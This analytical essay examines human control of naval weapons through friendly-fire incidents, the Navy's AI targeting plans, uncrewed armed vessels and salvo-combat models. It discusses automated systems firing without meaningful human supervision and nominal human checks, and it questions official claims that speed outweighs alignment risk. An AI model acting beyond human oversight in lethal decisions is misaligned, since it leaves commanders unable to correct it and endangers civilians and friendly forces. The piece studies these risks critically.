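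Phalanx has also hurt people in peacetime exercises. In October 1989 the gun on USS El Paso hit a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell. Some rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer. The falling drone was no longer dangerous, but it still met the gun's criteria.

In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target during an exercise in the Pacific. Both crew members ejected safely. The gun had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target behind it, but an investigation found that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range. He could have waited, because nobody was attacking the ship.

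### USS Gravely

Phalanx worked as intended on 30 January 2024, when USS Gravely used it to intercept a Houthi cruise missile about five seconds before impact. The Navy has not published an investigation or said which mode the gun was in.

With five seconds left, nobody had time to assess the missile from scratch and decide whether to fire. If the gun was in automatic mode, the crew had made their decision when they selected that mode. If an operator fired, that person must already have been following the missile and been ready to shoot. The two cases differ greatly in how much control a human had over the shot, but both required someone on the Gravely to prepare the gun in advance, which nobody on the Stark had done.

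The engagement was a near failure if the missile got so close because of late detection or hesitation, but if an earlier interceptor missed, we can learn little from it about how people performed.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's truck-mounted air-defence system, shows what can happen when a machine misclassifies an aircraft and its operators have learned to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

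On 23 March a battery in Kuwait fired at a British Tornado returning to base. The system had classified the jet as a missile homing in on the battery's own radar. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. More time would have helped most clearly in this case, because the crew would have received new evidence about the target. But they believed a missile was heading for them, and they had been trained to engage early and trust the system.

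On 2 April another battery killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The battery's display showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. In Scharre's account in *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to ready, intending to prepare for a shot, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready. A person took the last step before the launch without realising it. A supervisor's veto gives no protection when the supervisor doesn't know that a launch is about to happen.

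John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied these failures at the Army's request and summarised his conclusions in *Patriot Wars* (2017). By his count, the two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that war. He argues that the Army had turned its operators into supervisors of an automated system without changing how it chose and trained them. Crews practised console drills until they could do them quickly, but they had far less practice in recognising when the system was wrong, and they had nothing to do for most of a watch. Hawley doubts that a person in this position can reliably provide a safety check, and thinks the check would be worth having only with much deeper training.

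His diagnosis partly applies to ships. The Gettysburg's watch team had too little practice with the aircraft it was protecting, and it trusted equipment that had failed. But in Kuwait the Patriot system classified the Tornado as a missile, whereas the Gettysburg's crew concluded on their own that a friendly aircraft was one. Teaching operators to doubt the system's classification would have protected well against the Patriot error but might not have prevented the Gettysburg's. The ship's crew needed to question the absence of a friendly signal, which is harder to notice than a false alarm on the screen.

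### Ships that defended themselves and ships that did not

In a 1994 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, US Navy officer John Schulte collected the known anti-ship missile attacks and compared hit rates according to whether the target had defences and used them. About nine in ten missiles hit when the target had no defences, as with most merchant ships. The rate was 68 per cent against ships that could have defended themselves but did not, and 26 per cent against ships that defended themselves by shooting, jamming or using decoys.

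The drop from 68 to 26 per cent overstates what a ship gains by starting to fire. Crews who defended themselves had usually noticed the missile early, and a missile detected early may be easier to stop or evade for other reasons. The rate for defended ships would also be considerably higher without the attacks on Israeli boats in the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours. Those boats used jamming and chaff against some fifty missiles, and none hit. Most of the missiles in Schulte's data were older and slower than those a fleet would worry about now.

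Even so, the middle group is relevant to the argument about human control because its crews had weapons or decoys and did not use them in time. It includes the Stark and the British destroyer HMS Sheffield, which an Argentine Exocet hit off the Falkland Islands on 4 May 1982. Another British ship, HMS Glasgow, had picked up the attackers' radar, launched chaff and broadcast a warning, but officers in the fleet had heard several similar false alarms and discounted this one. The Sheffield's air defence officer was out of the operations room, and the ship launched no chaff.

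In a later example, Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, hit the Israeli corvette Hanit with a cruise missile in July 2006, killing four sailors. The crew did not have the ship's missile defences running because nobody had told them that Hezbollah might have such a weapon, and because friendly aircraft were flying nearby. Switching off automatic defences may be the right choice to protect friendly pilots, but it can also lead to the loss of the ship.

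The crews of these ships misjudged the danger beforehand or never noticed the missile. None of the ships was hit because an officer took too long to consider a proposal to fire, so faster approval wouldn't have changed much. Automatic defences might have helped if the crews had been willing to leave them on. An officer in the right room who took the warning seriously would have helped too.

### The Red Sea and the Iran war

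The Red Sea campaign is the longest recent test of naval missile defence. Houthi forces tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times before the Gettysburg incident, according to Marine Corps Times, and no missile or drone hit an American warship. In January 2025 Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the US Navy's surface forces, said its ships had fired 120 SM-2s, 80 SM-6s and about 20 other interceptors in the campaign.

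If the Gettysburg's two shots at friendly aircraft are the only mistakes in that total, the error rate is about 1 in 110 interceptors, far lower than Hawley's 18 per cent for Patriot. The comparison is crude because crews often fire two interceptors at one target, while Hawley counted engagements, and because a ship can only make this mistake when friendly aircraft are nearby. A fair rate would compare wrong shots with how often a friendly aircraft came close enough to be mistaken for a threat. The Navy has not published that number and may not have counted it.

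Allied ships made mistakes too. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two interceptors at an American MQ-9 drone. Neither reached it because of a technical malfunction, according to Business Insider. An equipment failure saved the drone from the crew's wrong decision, which is roughly the reverse of what people expect from a human check.

The evidence from the 2026 war with Iran is thinner. As of early December, no official investigation of a shipboard engagement in that war appears to be public. The command statements and shootdown totals mentioned earlier are evidence that crews and combat systems can deal with mixed attacks, but they don't show who approved each shot, how long it took or whether a crew nearly fired at the wrong aircraft.

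### Why the public record is lopsided

Most of what people know about human control at sea comes from the occasions when it failed, because a navy has to explain a lost jet or a dead crew. When an operator notices that an "unknown" is a returning fighter and corrects the label, the navy has little reason to publish a report and may not even write one.

Suppose one navy's crews come close to shooting down 100 friendly aircraft over several years and catch the mistake in 95 cases. Another navy's crews come close ten times and catch the mistake in five. The public learns of five disasters from each navy, although the first navy's checks work 95% of the time and the second's only half the time. Investigators can explain well what went wrong in each disaster, but they can't calculate the success rate from disasters alone.

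The Gettysburg case has examples of both kinds of missing evidence. The US military's first statement mentioned only the jet that was shot down. A source told Fox News that the cruiser had also fired at a second. The public learned about the third jet a year later from an investigation, which the Navy would not have needed if the cruiser had held fire on all three.

The bias also works in favour of the machines. When an automatic gun ignores a friendly helicopter or hits a missile, the crew records the event as routine. If the gun fires at a flock of birds over empty sea, the incident may also go no further than the ship's records. Phalanx has few known accidents in more than four decades of service, but nobody outside the navies that use it can say how many hours it has spent in automatic mode with friendly aircraft in range.

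## AI in fleet targeting and on uncrewed vessels

The automation in those incidents followed written rules. When the Phalanx on USS El Paso fired at a drone that was already falling, investigators could compare the drone's path with the gun's criteria and see why. The US Navy is now adopting AI that doesn't work from written rules. Much of it will go to headquarters that choose targets ashore, and their staff usually have hours to decide.

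### Learned systems and written rules

An officer can read a doctrine statement and work out, before any aircraft takes off, that a fighter hurrying back to its carrier will meet the statement's conditions, but nobody can predict a learned classifier's answers by reading it. Engineers build a classifier by giving software thousands of labelled examples, such as radar images of ships, and letting it adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It may learn to tell missile boats from fishing boats by the shape of the hull or by the naval harbour in the background. If it relies on the harbour, it will mislabel a fishing boat that ties up there.

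A classifier's error rate on a set of test cases is a poor guide to how it will perform on cases unlike those in the set. For example, Babick, a retired naval officer, writes in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* that a model trained on peacetime steaming to predict engine-room breakdowns may give dangerously inaccurate advice in combat, when the crew drives the machinery much harder.

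Language models can also combine reports in different formats and list options. They make distinctive mistakes, such as fluently describing a report that doesn't exist. Developers turn a language model into an agent by letting it run searches and operate other software without a person ordering each step. An early mistake can then affect everything that follows.

The Naval War College paper *Cognifying the OODA Loop* (Szeligowski, 2018) proposed automating the orienting and deciding parts of Boyd's loop. Szeligowski cites the fighting off Guadalcanal in 1942, when some American ships had radar but the commander could not or would not use what it showed. This example is a good argument for tools that sort data. But Szeligowski also follows Boyd in treating experience and culture as stronger influences on orientation than new information. He ranks new information last, and that is mainly what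 a tool that summarises the latest reports would improve.

### What the Navy has and what it plans

The Navy directs its numbered fleets, such as the Fifth Fleet in Bahrain, from headquarters called Maritime Operations Centers. Much of the work there is slow. *Leading the Digital Fight*, by Halton and Reiffen, describes dozens of analysts making PowerPoint slides and searching separate databases with outdated tools. Software could save much of that time without being used in decisions to fire.

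In February 2026 the Navy was still piloting AI to support decisions, track activity at sea, and manage the "kill web", which links sensors and weapons across many units. FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) quotes Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, as saying he was "not satisfied" with progress. Two months later, Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza said that AI in the Navy's maritime operations centers would anticipate an adversary's actions and recommend courses of action "as we integrate" the technology, according to *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says* (Taylor, 2026).

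The Pentagon's most ambitious targeting tool, Agent Network, is also at an early stage. According to the Pentagon's June announcement, as reported in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026), its agents are meant to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, while people keep authority over targeting decisions. Testing was still to come, so "within seconds" is a design aim, and it covers only the time the software takes to produce the options.

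| Tool | Purpose | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic modes of Aegis and Phalanx | Fire at contacts that meet set criteria | In service for decades |
| Commercial language models | Analyse targets and help plan strikes | Reportedly used in the war with Iran |
| Thunderforge agents | Help joint staffs write and simulate plans | Deployed at the Pacific and European commands |
| AI in Maritime Operations Centers | Recommend courses of action to fleet commanders | Decision-support pilots, with wider use planned |
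| Agent Network | Turn intelligence into options for commanders | Launched in June, with testing to follow |
| Language models and agents aboard warships | Support crews when communications fail | Called for in the Navy's July strategy |

Wartime use is the hardest to assess. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* relays reports that the military used Anthropic's model Claude to analyze targets and plan strikes against Iran. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military also used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Neither account shows what the model contributed to the choice of any target.

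No public account from 2026 appears to describe a language model connected to the fire control of an American warship. Newer AI for ship combat systems is still mostly in pilot projects or planning.

### Mean Time to Effect

On 14 July 2026, the Navy announced its *Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out a five-step "Bits2Effects Cycle". The Navy is to collect data from its sensors and weapons, move the data off ships even when communications are poor, decide who may see it, build tools with it, and put the results to use (Barrett, *Navy develops strategy to weaponize data, AI*, 2026). The lessons then go back into the cycle. The main measure of success is Mean Time to Effect, the average time from capturing new data to a military response or adaptation.

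This promise to shorten the OODA loop mostly concerns a slow loop, in which the Navy learns from its data and adapts. A year earlier Stuart Wagner, then the department's chief data and AI officer, had complained that the Navy could not turn its data into new tactics or technical updates fast enough, according to Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025). The software company Domino cites a six-day cycle in the Navy's Project AMMO as an example of rapid adaptation. Faster adaptation doesn't reduce the time a tactical action officer has to decide, and it could even help that officer. If the Navy had learned faster, it might have fixed the Gettysburg's faulty identification equipment, or at least warned the watch about it, in time to prevent the shootdown.

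Mean Time to Effect is an average time, so it doesn't show whether the effect was good. Suppose an update takes ten days, including four that engineers spend testing it against recordings of past traffic. Skipping the tests would improve Mean Time to Effect by 40 per cent, even if the update made returning fighters more likely to appear as "unknown". A bad update can endanger aircraft near every ship that installs it, whereas a badly written doctrine statement endangers those near one ship. The Navy could guard against this by reporting error rates beside the times.

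The strategy also creates an AI War Council to approve in advance the changes that commanders may make in wartime to data sharing, classification and the use of AI. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) gives the deadline as the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which ends in December 2026. Like a captain writing a doctrine statement, the council can deliberate without the pressure of combat, but it has to judge software that may not exist yet. The U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) says the department wants to push decisions about risk "to the lowest level". Officers at that level know their ship and its waters best, but they are badly placed to test a model that somebody else trained.

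### Is slowness riskier than "imperfect alignment"?

The strategy's most disputed claim originated in January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Navy adopted the same position in July, according to The Decoder. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth doesn't define the word, so he may also be referring to ordinary errors.

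A navy that spends three years approving an AI tool leaves its staff to do the work by hand in the meantime, and tired analysts miss things too. For some tools, the risk of delay clearly outweighs the risk of error. If software wrongly predicts that a pump will fail, a sailor wastes an hour inspecting it, but a missed failure might disable the ship, so a few false alarms don't justify delaying the software.

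The comparison comes out differently for target identification, because a mistake can kill people before anyone discovers it. Hegseth compares two risks without estimating the size of either, and the same answer can't be right for both pumps and occupied buildings. It seems better to judge a model by the specific task officials want it for, as a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the military, argues in The Cipher Brief.

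Testing for each task takes time, but the January strategy calls for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. A rough calculation suggests this is demanding but not unreasonable. To be 95 per cent confident that a classifier is wrong less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 representative cases without a single error. If an analyst needs ten minutes to establish the right answer for each new case, that is 500 hours of work, or about three analysts working full-time for a month. The Navy can afford three analysts, but finding 3,000 cases that resemble the next war is harder, and testers must repeat the test for every new model.

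Moving fast and testing properly are compatible if somebody pays for the testing. But Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove blockers, and he sets up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. He also asks for measures of "mission impact", so a critic in Inkstick overstates the case by concluding that success now depends on the rate of adoption and not on reliability. Hegseth doesn't ask for an error rate, though, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't fill that gap because it has no testing protocols specific to AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

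### One target ashore, before and after

Suppose a fleet's staff suspects that a warehouse near a foreign port holds anti-ship missiles, and the admiral is considering a Tomahawk strike. The hours below are invented, but the tasks are typical.

| Task | By hand | With AI tools | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect reports and images | 8 hours | 10 minutes | Searching databases and copying |
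| Confirm what is in the building | 6 hours | 6 hours | Waiting for a new image and a second source |
| Choose the weapon and aim point | 2 hours | 30 minutes | Comparing options |
| Estimate civilian harm | 3 hours | 3 hours | Finding out who lives and works nearby |
| Legal review | 1 hour | 1 hour | Weighing the expected harm against the military gain |
| Admiral's decision | 1 hour | 1 hour | Questions to the staff |
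| Total | 21 hours | 11 hours 40 minutes | |

The tools save more than nine hours, nearly all of it on searching and comparing. An agent can find an old database entry about the warehouse in a second, but if the missiles left last year and a furniture company moved in, the staff only learns this by looking again. The tools can't make a satellite pass overhead sooner. Software can also quickly calculate how far the blast will reach and count the roofs within that distance. It can't tell from the roofs how many people sleep in the buildings, so estimating civilian harm should speed up much less than searching does. The legal review depends on both what is in the warehouse now and how many civilians the strike could harm.

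The admiral decides whether the staff keeps those 11 hours for checking and deciding. If the admiral wants a decision within two hours, the software's tasks still take 40 minutes, which leaves people 80 minutes to do 11 hours of work. They will probably rely on the old image and on the software's guess about the residents.

Legal reviews can also get shorter without anyone ordering it. A lawyer who spends an hour on each target can review eight in a working day. If the tools generate 40 targets and the admiral wants to strike them all tomorrow, the lawyer has 12 minutes for each. The admiral could assign four more lawyers or strike fewer targets, but somebody has to notice the shortage of time first. The same software may also draft the identification, the harm estimate and the summary for the lawyer, in which case the three checks share their errors, as they did on the Gettysburg.

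*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not ensure control when AI recommends targets, because it leaves less time to intervene. There is little public evidence of how much time these tools save. The most specific figure comes from Scale AI's marketing material, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which draws on the Thunderforge project. Planning teams with AI agents finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with work that was as good or better, in what *Media Monitor* (2026) describes as independent testing by an unnamed defence research organisation. If that means 36 per cent less time, a ten-hour task would take 6.4 hours. The Decoder reports a much larger reduction for a submarine planning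 task, from 160 hours to ten minutes. Neither result shows what happened to legal review or to estimates of civilian harm.

The admiral can delay the attack on the warehouse because there is no incoming missile to stop. If the second source hasn't answered by evening, the attack can wait until morning, at the risk that somebody moves the stored missiles overnight. Other targets allow less time. A mobile launcher may drive away in half an hour, and one that is about to fire at a ship is close to a problem of self-defence. Even then the staff usually has minutes, and commanders decide how many launchers they will let escape in order to identify targets better. The proposed five-second pause would apply to attacks like these, but it would add almost nothing to a review that needs hours.

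David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it. The warehouse example shows how AI that supports the kill chain can gradually come to control it. The admiral makes the final decision in both columns of the table, but has much less control over the outcome when given 80 minutes and only the software's three best options, and automation bias reduces that control further.

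### A former officer's requirements

Babick writes from the point of view of a destroyer's executive officer, the second in command. He wants AI aboard to run entirely on the ship's own hardware, because satellite links fail, enemies jam them, and a ship that transmits can reveal its position. He also wants the crew to be able to trace the system's reasoning back to source data. In his view, the system should measurably reduce the crew's workload without destabilising the ship's networks, and it should fail "loudly enough that watch standers notice". He would keep final authority with the accountable officers.

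Babick has a commercial interest in the first requirement because he works for EdgeRunner, whose business is AI that runs locally, but the requirement is still sound. The demand for loud failure is the most important for air defence, as the Gettysburg's unnoticed faults showed, and the hardest for engineers to meet. A broken radio can trigger an alarm, but a classifier given an image of an unfamiliar kind of drone may produce a wrong answer with high confidence and no warning. Tracing also has limits, because users can often trace a classifier's answer only to the picture, while they can trace a summary to the report it came from.

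Before fielding any tool, Babick would ask whether a manual process exists, whether the watch can work without the tool, and whether the crew's knowledge has "migrated into the tool". He compares the danger to the way satellite navigation eroded the Navy's skill at navigating by the stars within a generation. A captain could check for this loss of skill by switching the tool off during some exercises and comparing how many tracks the watch identifies correctly with and without it.

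Babick considers maintenance, summaries of logs, emergency procedures and training the most promising uses of AI, and he doesn't include choosing targets. In *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center*, Posey, a serving naval flight officer, goes further and wants AI to help fleet staffs with threat detection and targeting. Like Babick, he says it should augment human judgement, not replace it, and he warns of bias and of systems that misread the context. The two officers disagree less than it seems, because Posey is writing about a headquarters ashore with a large staff and Babick about a ship that may be cut off.

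### Vessels with nobody aboard

An uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to staff a combat information center or switch off a gun by hand. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, designed its test vessel Defiant from the start to operate without a crew, under a programme called NOMARS (No Manning Required Ship). *The Autonomous Revolution*, by Americans for Stronger Navy, a group that campaigns for a larger fleet, says that not having to make room for people gives the ship longer endurance and allows quicker changes of payload. Defiant is a demonstrator for the ship itself, so it provides no evidence of how well such a vessel could choose targets.

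People can supervise an uncrewed vessel only while its radio or satellite link holds. The U.S. Naval Institute has published the argument that the war in Ukraine showed this link to be the most vulnerable part of a remotely piloted drone. Drones, including those on and under the water, will therefore have to work longer without transmitting and classify more threats for themselves. Losing human supervision in this way has little to do with speed, because a vessel could have an hour to decide about a contact and still be unable to reach its supervisor.

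Designers can make an armed vessel hold its fire whenever it loses contact, but then an enemy can disarm it with a jammer. If they let it keep firing within preset limits, the enemy can control how long it goes without supervision. In the earlier example of the captain's narrow sector, the risk of firing on something harmless was about 1 in 300 over twenty minutes. If jamming leaves the same rule in force for 12 hours on an uncrewed vessel, the risk is about 11 per cent, and after three days it is just over half. Designers can avoid much of this risk by making the permission expire, say twenty minutes after the last contact. Some commanders will find that hard to accept, because the vessel would be unable to fire for most of a long outage.

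The case for automatic defence is also weaker when nobody is aboard. A frigate's crew leaves Phalanx running because sailors may die if it doesn't fire. An uncrewed vessel can try jamming and decoys and wait for better evidence, since the worst outcome for those aboard a crewed ship doesn't arise. Losing the vessel could still matter to people elsewhere, for instance if it carries interceptors that a nearby destroyer depends on. Automatic fire also puts a fishing crew that strays too close at just as much risk as it would from a crewed ship. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 extends its exemption from senior approval to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, but nobody can supervise the weapons on a vessel that has lost its communications link.

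### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across all the services. According to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, it is to have "service-like authorities", and Hegseth spoke of joining procurement to operations so that operators and engineers can adapt equipment together. Until the command exists, a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it under Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a senior chief in the Navy SEALs.

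Under a memorandum of 30 November obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the Pentagon is to nominate a commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at an initial level by 1 October. The command needs legislation, but West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if Congress doesn't act.

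Its approved mission is to work with industry to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed forces, and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The published mission does not mention supervision or what an armed vessel may do after it loses contact. A command that buys many such vessels will have to settle both questions before they sail, because there may be no way to send them new orders afterwards.

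## The argument that automation outruns human control, premise by premise

Officials who want vessels that can fight without orders, and campaigners who want to ban them, can both start from the belief that people are becoming too slow to control weapons at sea. The argument for that belief has four premises:

1. Faster threats and rivals' automation shrink the time available for a decision.
2. Competition rewards navies that remove human steps.
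3. Below some duration, a human check is only nominal.
4. Limits that people set in advance can't replace a check on the individual target.

Competition and shrinking time to respond would each explain why navies shorten or drop human checks. The other two premises rule out two obvious replies, that a short check still provides human control and that a captain can make the decision beforehand.

Few people hold all four premises. John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, head of the AI company SparkCognition, are the best-known advocates of the premises about time and competition. They call the result "hyperwar", a term they used in an article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, as C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) reports. In an extract from their later writing in FORCE, an Indian defence magazine, they define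 it as conflict in which "human decision-making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that responses become nearly instantaneous. Husain has since written a little more cautiously, in an article for NDU Press (2021), that automation would eventually minimise human control over most decisions.

James Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Aberdeen, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022). He agrees that rivalry pushes armed forces to automate. He also thinks that people under stress defer to machines, and that algorithms with fixed aims cope badly with the surprises of war. But he denies that speed decides who wins, and he expects automation to make human judgement more important. Allen and Husain's case therefore depends on a premise about competition that Johnson disputes, though he supplies much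 of the support for the premises about nominal checks and advance limits.

### Shrinking time, and sensors that give some of it back

Ryan Hilger, a US Navy engineering officer, applies the claim about time to ships in an article republished by the naval history site Station HYPO. He writes that an Exocet took almost two minutes to cover the 20 nautical miles to the Stark, that a Russian Kalibr could do it in 45 seconds, and that hypersonic missiles would be faster still. He concludes that people "simply cannot cope with the speed of future naval combat".

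Hilger is right about the missiles, but his two historical cases don't support his argument well. By his own account, the Iraqi jet behaved in a confusing and threatening way for an hour before the Stark's crew had two minutes left. The Vincennes's crew had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch. For the Vincennes, he proposes software that compares a contact with airline timetables and past traffic. This automation would have helped the officers stay in control by giving them a better answer earlier.

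Automated sensing can also lengthen the decision window directly. By the earlier window formula, if missiles become twice as fast, the crew keeps the same window by tracking them over twice the distance before the intercept. The example missile, flying at 900 m/s, left about 16 seconds when the ship had only its own radar. If another radar supplies the track from 60 km, the missile would have to fly at about 2,040 m/s, six times the speed of sound, to cut the window back to 16 seconds. No missile in service is known to fly that fast a few metres above the sea, where the air is densest.

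An opponent can take away this extra time by jamming the data link, shooting down the aircraft that carries the distant radar, or sending more missiles. Rival automation matters most here because it can help the attacker's staff bring in missiles and drones from several directions at once, though it can't speed up a missile already in flight. If 20 contacts approach and one officer has 73 seconds, each contact gets less than four seconds. If software correctly sets aside 16 of them as scheduled flights, the other four get about 18 seconds each. The officer gains useful time but now depends on the software being right about the 16.

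So the time available to respond is shrinking for a ship that faces a large mixed attack, or that has only its own radar to detect fast sea-skimming missiles. It isn't shrinking in every engagement, and navies have some choice about how far it shrinks.

### Why firing first pays

Allen says that a country has to move through the loop quickly to win. According to NSI's summary of a briefing he gave with Husain, the United States would decide and adapt more slowly than its opponent, and hit less accurately, if it lagged behind in automation. In *Supremacy by Accelerated Warfare through the Comprehension Barrier and Beyond*, Kallberg (2018) goes further, arguing that past a certain speed in cyber war, only the faster side can understand what is happening and the slower side no longer has an OODA loop. He presents this as a research note to start a discussion and does not test it.

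Scharre shares the worry but not the enthusiasm. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he asked how the United States would respond to competitors whose machines made bad decisions, but faster. Even a navy that prefers to keep people in charge may feel it has to match their speed.

The best mathematical support for this premise at sea comes from Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, treats a missile battle as an exchange of salvos instead of a steady stream of gunfire. If fleet A fires at fleet B, then

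ships B loses = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

where A and B are the numbers of ships, α is the number of well-aimed missiles each A ship fires, b₃ is the number of incoming missiles each B ship can stop, and b₁ is the number of hits that put one B ship out of action. Swapping the two sides gives A's losses.

In *Distributed Maritime Operations*, Cowden works through a case with six identical ships on each side. Each ship fires eight missiles, can stop six, and is out of action after 2.64 hits. If both fleets launch before either is hit, 48 missiles fly at each fleet and its defences stop 36. The 12 that get through to each fleet put about 4.5 of its ships out of action.

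Now suppose B's missiles arrive before A has launched. A then has the fighting strength of about one and a half ships and can fire about 12 missiles. B can stop 36, so it loses nothing, and the order of firing has decided a battle between equal fleets.

Striking first can matter more than having the larger force. Hughes judged from the carrier battles of 1942 that one carrier's aircraft could put about one enemy carrier out of action. By that estimate, three carriers that strike first disable two enemy carriers without loss, but if the two strike first, the larger force is left with one carrier and can no longer win.

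A commander who believes these figures has a reason to remove anything that delays the launch, including an officer's approval. But the advantage of firing first depends on attack being stronger than defence. If each of Cowden's ships could stop seven missiles instead of six, losses would fall by half, to about 2.3 ships a side. If each could stop eight, no missile would get through and neither fleet would gain by firing first. A navy can therefore reduce the pressure to automate its attacks by buying better defences and decoys.

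### What two minutes of approval cost in the model

Launching slightly earlier does not give a fleet the full advantage of firing first. Cowden explains that a fleet fires "effectively first" only if its missiles hit before the enemy can launch. A missile flying at 300 m/s takes about 11 minutes to cover 200 km. Suppose human approval takes two minutes. If both fleets find each other at the same moment and only one skips approval, its missiles are still in the air when the other fleet fires. Skipping approval decides the battle only if the fleet would have launched between nine and eleven minutes before the enemy even with approval.

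Finding the enemy first can give a lead of an hour, which is why both Hughes and Cowden emphasize scouting, or detecting and locating the other fleet. Faster missiles do strengthen the case for haste. At 900 m/s, the flight takes less than four minutes, so two minutes of approval is more than half the lead a fleet needs.

In Hughes's fuller version of the model, poor aim can cancel the benefit of speed. This version multiplies the number of missiles fired by a scouting factor between 0 and 1. Suppose fleet A completes its loop faster and attacks first, but because it oriented hastily, it sends a quarter of its 48 missiles at decoys or the wrong ships. B's defences stop the 36 that are well aimed. A has now emptied its launchers, so B can take the time to locate A properly and put 4.5 of its ships out of action.

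These numbers illustrate James Johnson's point, but it holds only if the staff learns something in the extra two minutes that improves its picture of events. Otherwise the wait only loses time. More software won't necessarily improve that picture either. Raska warns of a "digital fog of war" in which several AI systems of varying reliability reinterpret the same events, so that nobody can tell which version to believe.

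The simple model has no element of chance, which *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* (Armstrong, 2005) added later. It assumes that defences stop every missile up to a limit and none after it. It also assumes that damage adds up smoothly, whereas 12 hits spread evenly over six ships might leave all six damaged but still fighting. Hughes gives command and control no term of its own because it affects so many of the other terms.

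For an argument about human control, the model's most serious omission is fishing boats, airliners, friendly ships and anyone else who isn't an enemy. A navy can use the equations to calculate how much delay human approval adds, but not how many wrong attacks it prevents. The model also assumes that the war has already begun. In a crisis, a captain may do best by not firing at all, since most tense encounters between warships end without a shot.

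Wargames may have the same bias. A participant in four futuristic wargames writes in Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* that the designers assumed the value of speed when they should have tested it. If so, the faster side's victory in such a game is weak evidence that speed wins.

Hughes's model is also about fleets attacking each other. A ship that shoots down an incoming missile is responding to someone else's first shot, so the model gives no reason to automate missile defence. The case for automating it rests on the decision window.

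### How short is too short?

Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues most clearly that a very short check doesn't count as a check. She imagines an officer who has time to read the software's 94 per cent confidence score for a target but not to ask what the other six per cent contains. The officer approves the strike and the system logs the approval. Viteznik calls this a human in the loop "in name only".

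Her proposed minimum of five seconds falls between limits she draws from two lines of research. She takes studies of drivers who take over from automation to suggest that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, and that they keep gaining understanding until about seven. For an upper limit, she cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made it harder for soldiers to tell friend from enemy.

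The ten-second upper limit doesn't follow from the case of soldiers working with ten-second-old positions, because an officer who waits ten seconds at a working console gets fresher data. Viteznik also writes that a Patriot operator had less than ten seconds before the Tornado shootdown of 2003, but the British inquiry put the crew's decision time at about a minute. The two-second lower limit is more plausible, since a person can exercise very little judgement in that time.

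But the time a check needs depends on how many questions remain unanswered. Five seconds is too short if the officer has to ask the carrier about an unidentified aircraft, as with the returning jet.

If the system can fire only at very low, very fast objects from the open sea, and the air controller has just confirmed that no friendly aircraft are out there, the officer may only need to check whether the radar has really followed this object in from seaward or has confused two tracks. Five seconds may be enough for that. No single number of seconds can separate real checks from nominal ones in both cases.

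Someone who thinks short checks are nominal can correctly reply that the officer has little to decide only because the captain has already made most of the decisions by choosing a narrow class of targets. A short veto is therefore only as good as the limits set in advance, and the dispute is about whether such limits can amount to control.

### Advance limits and the missile defence gun

James Johnson argues that algorithms defined in advance can't substitute for human judgement in war, because war keeps producing situations that nobody foresaw and adversaries often try to change the rules or invent new ones. He also asks whether a human decision based on data selected by a machine involves much more human agency than a fully automatic one.

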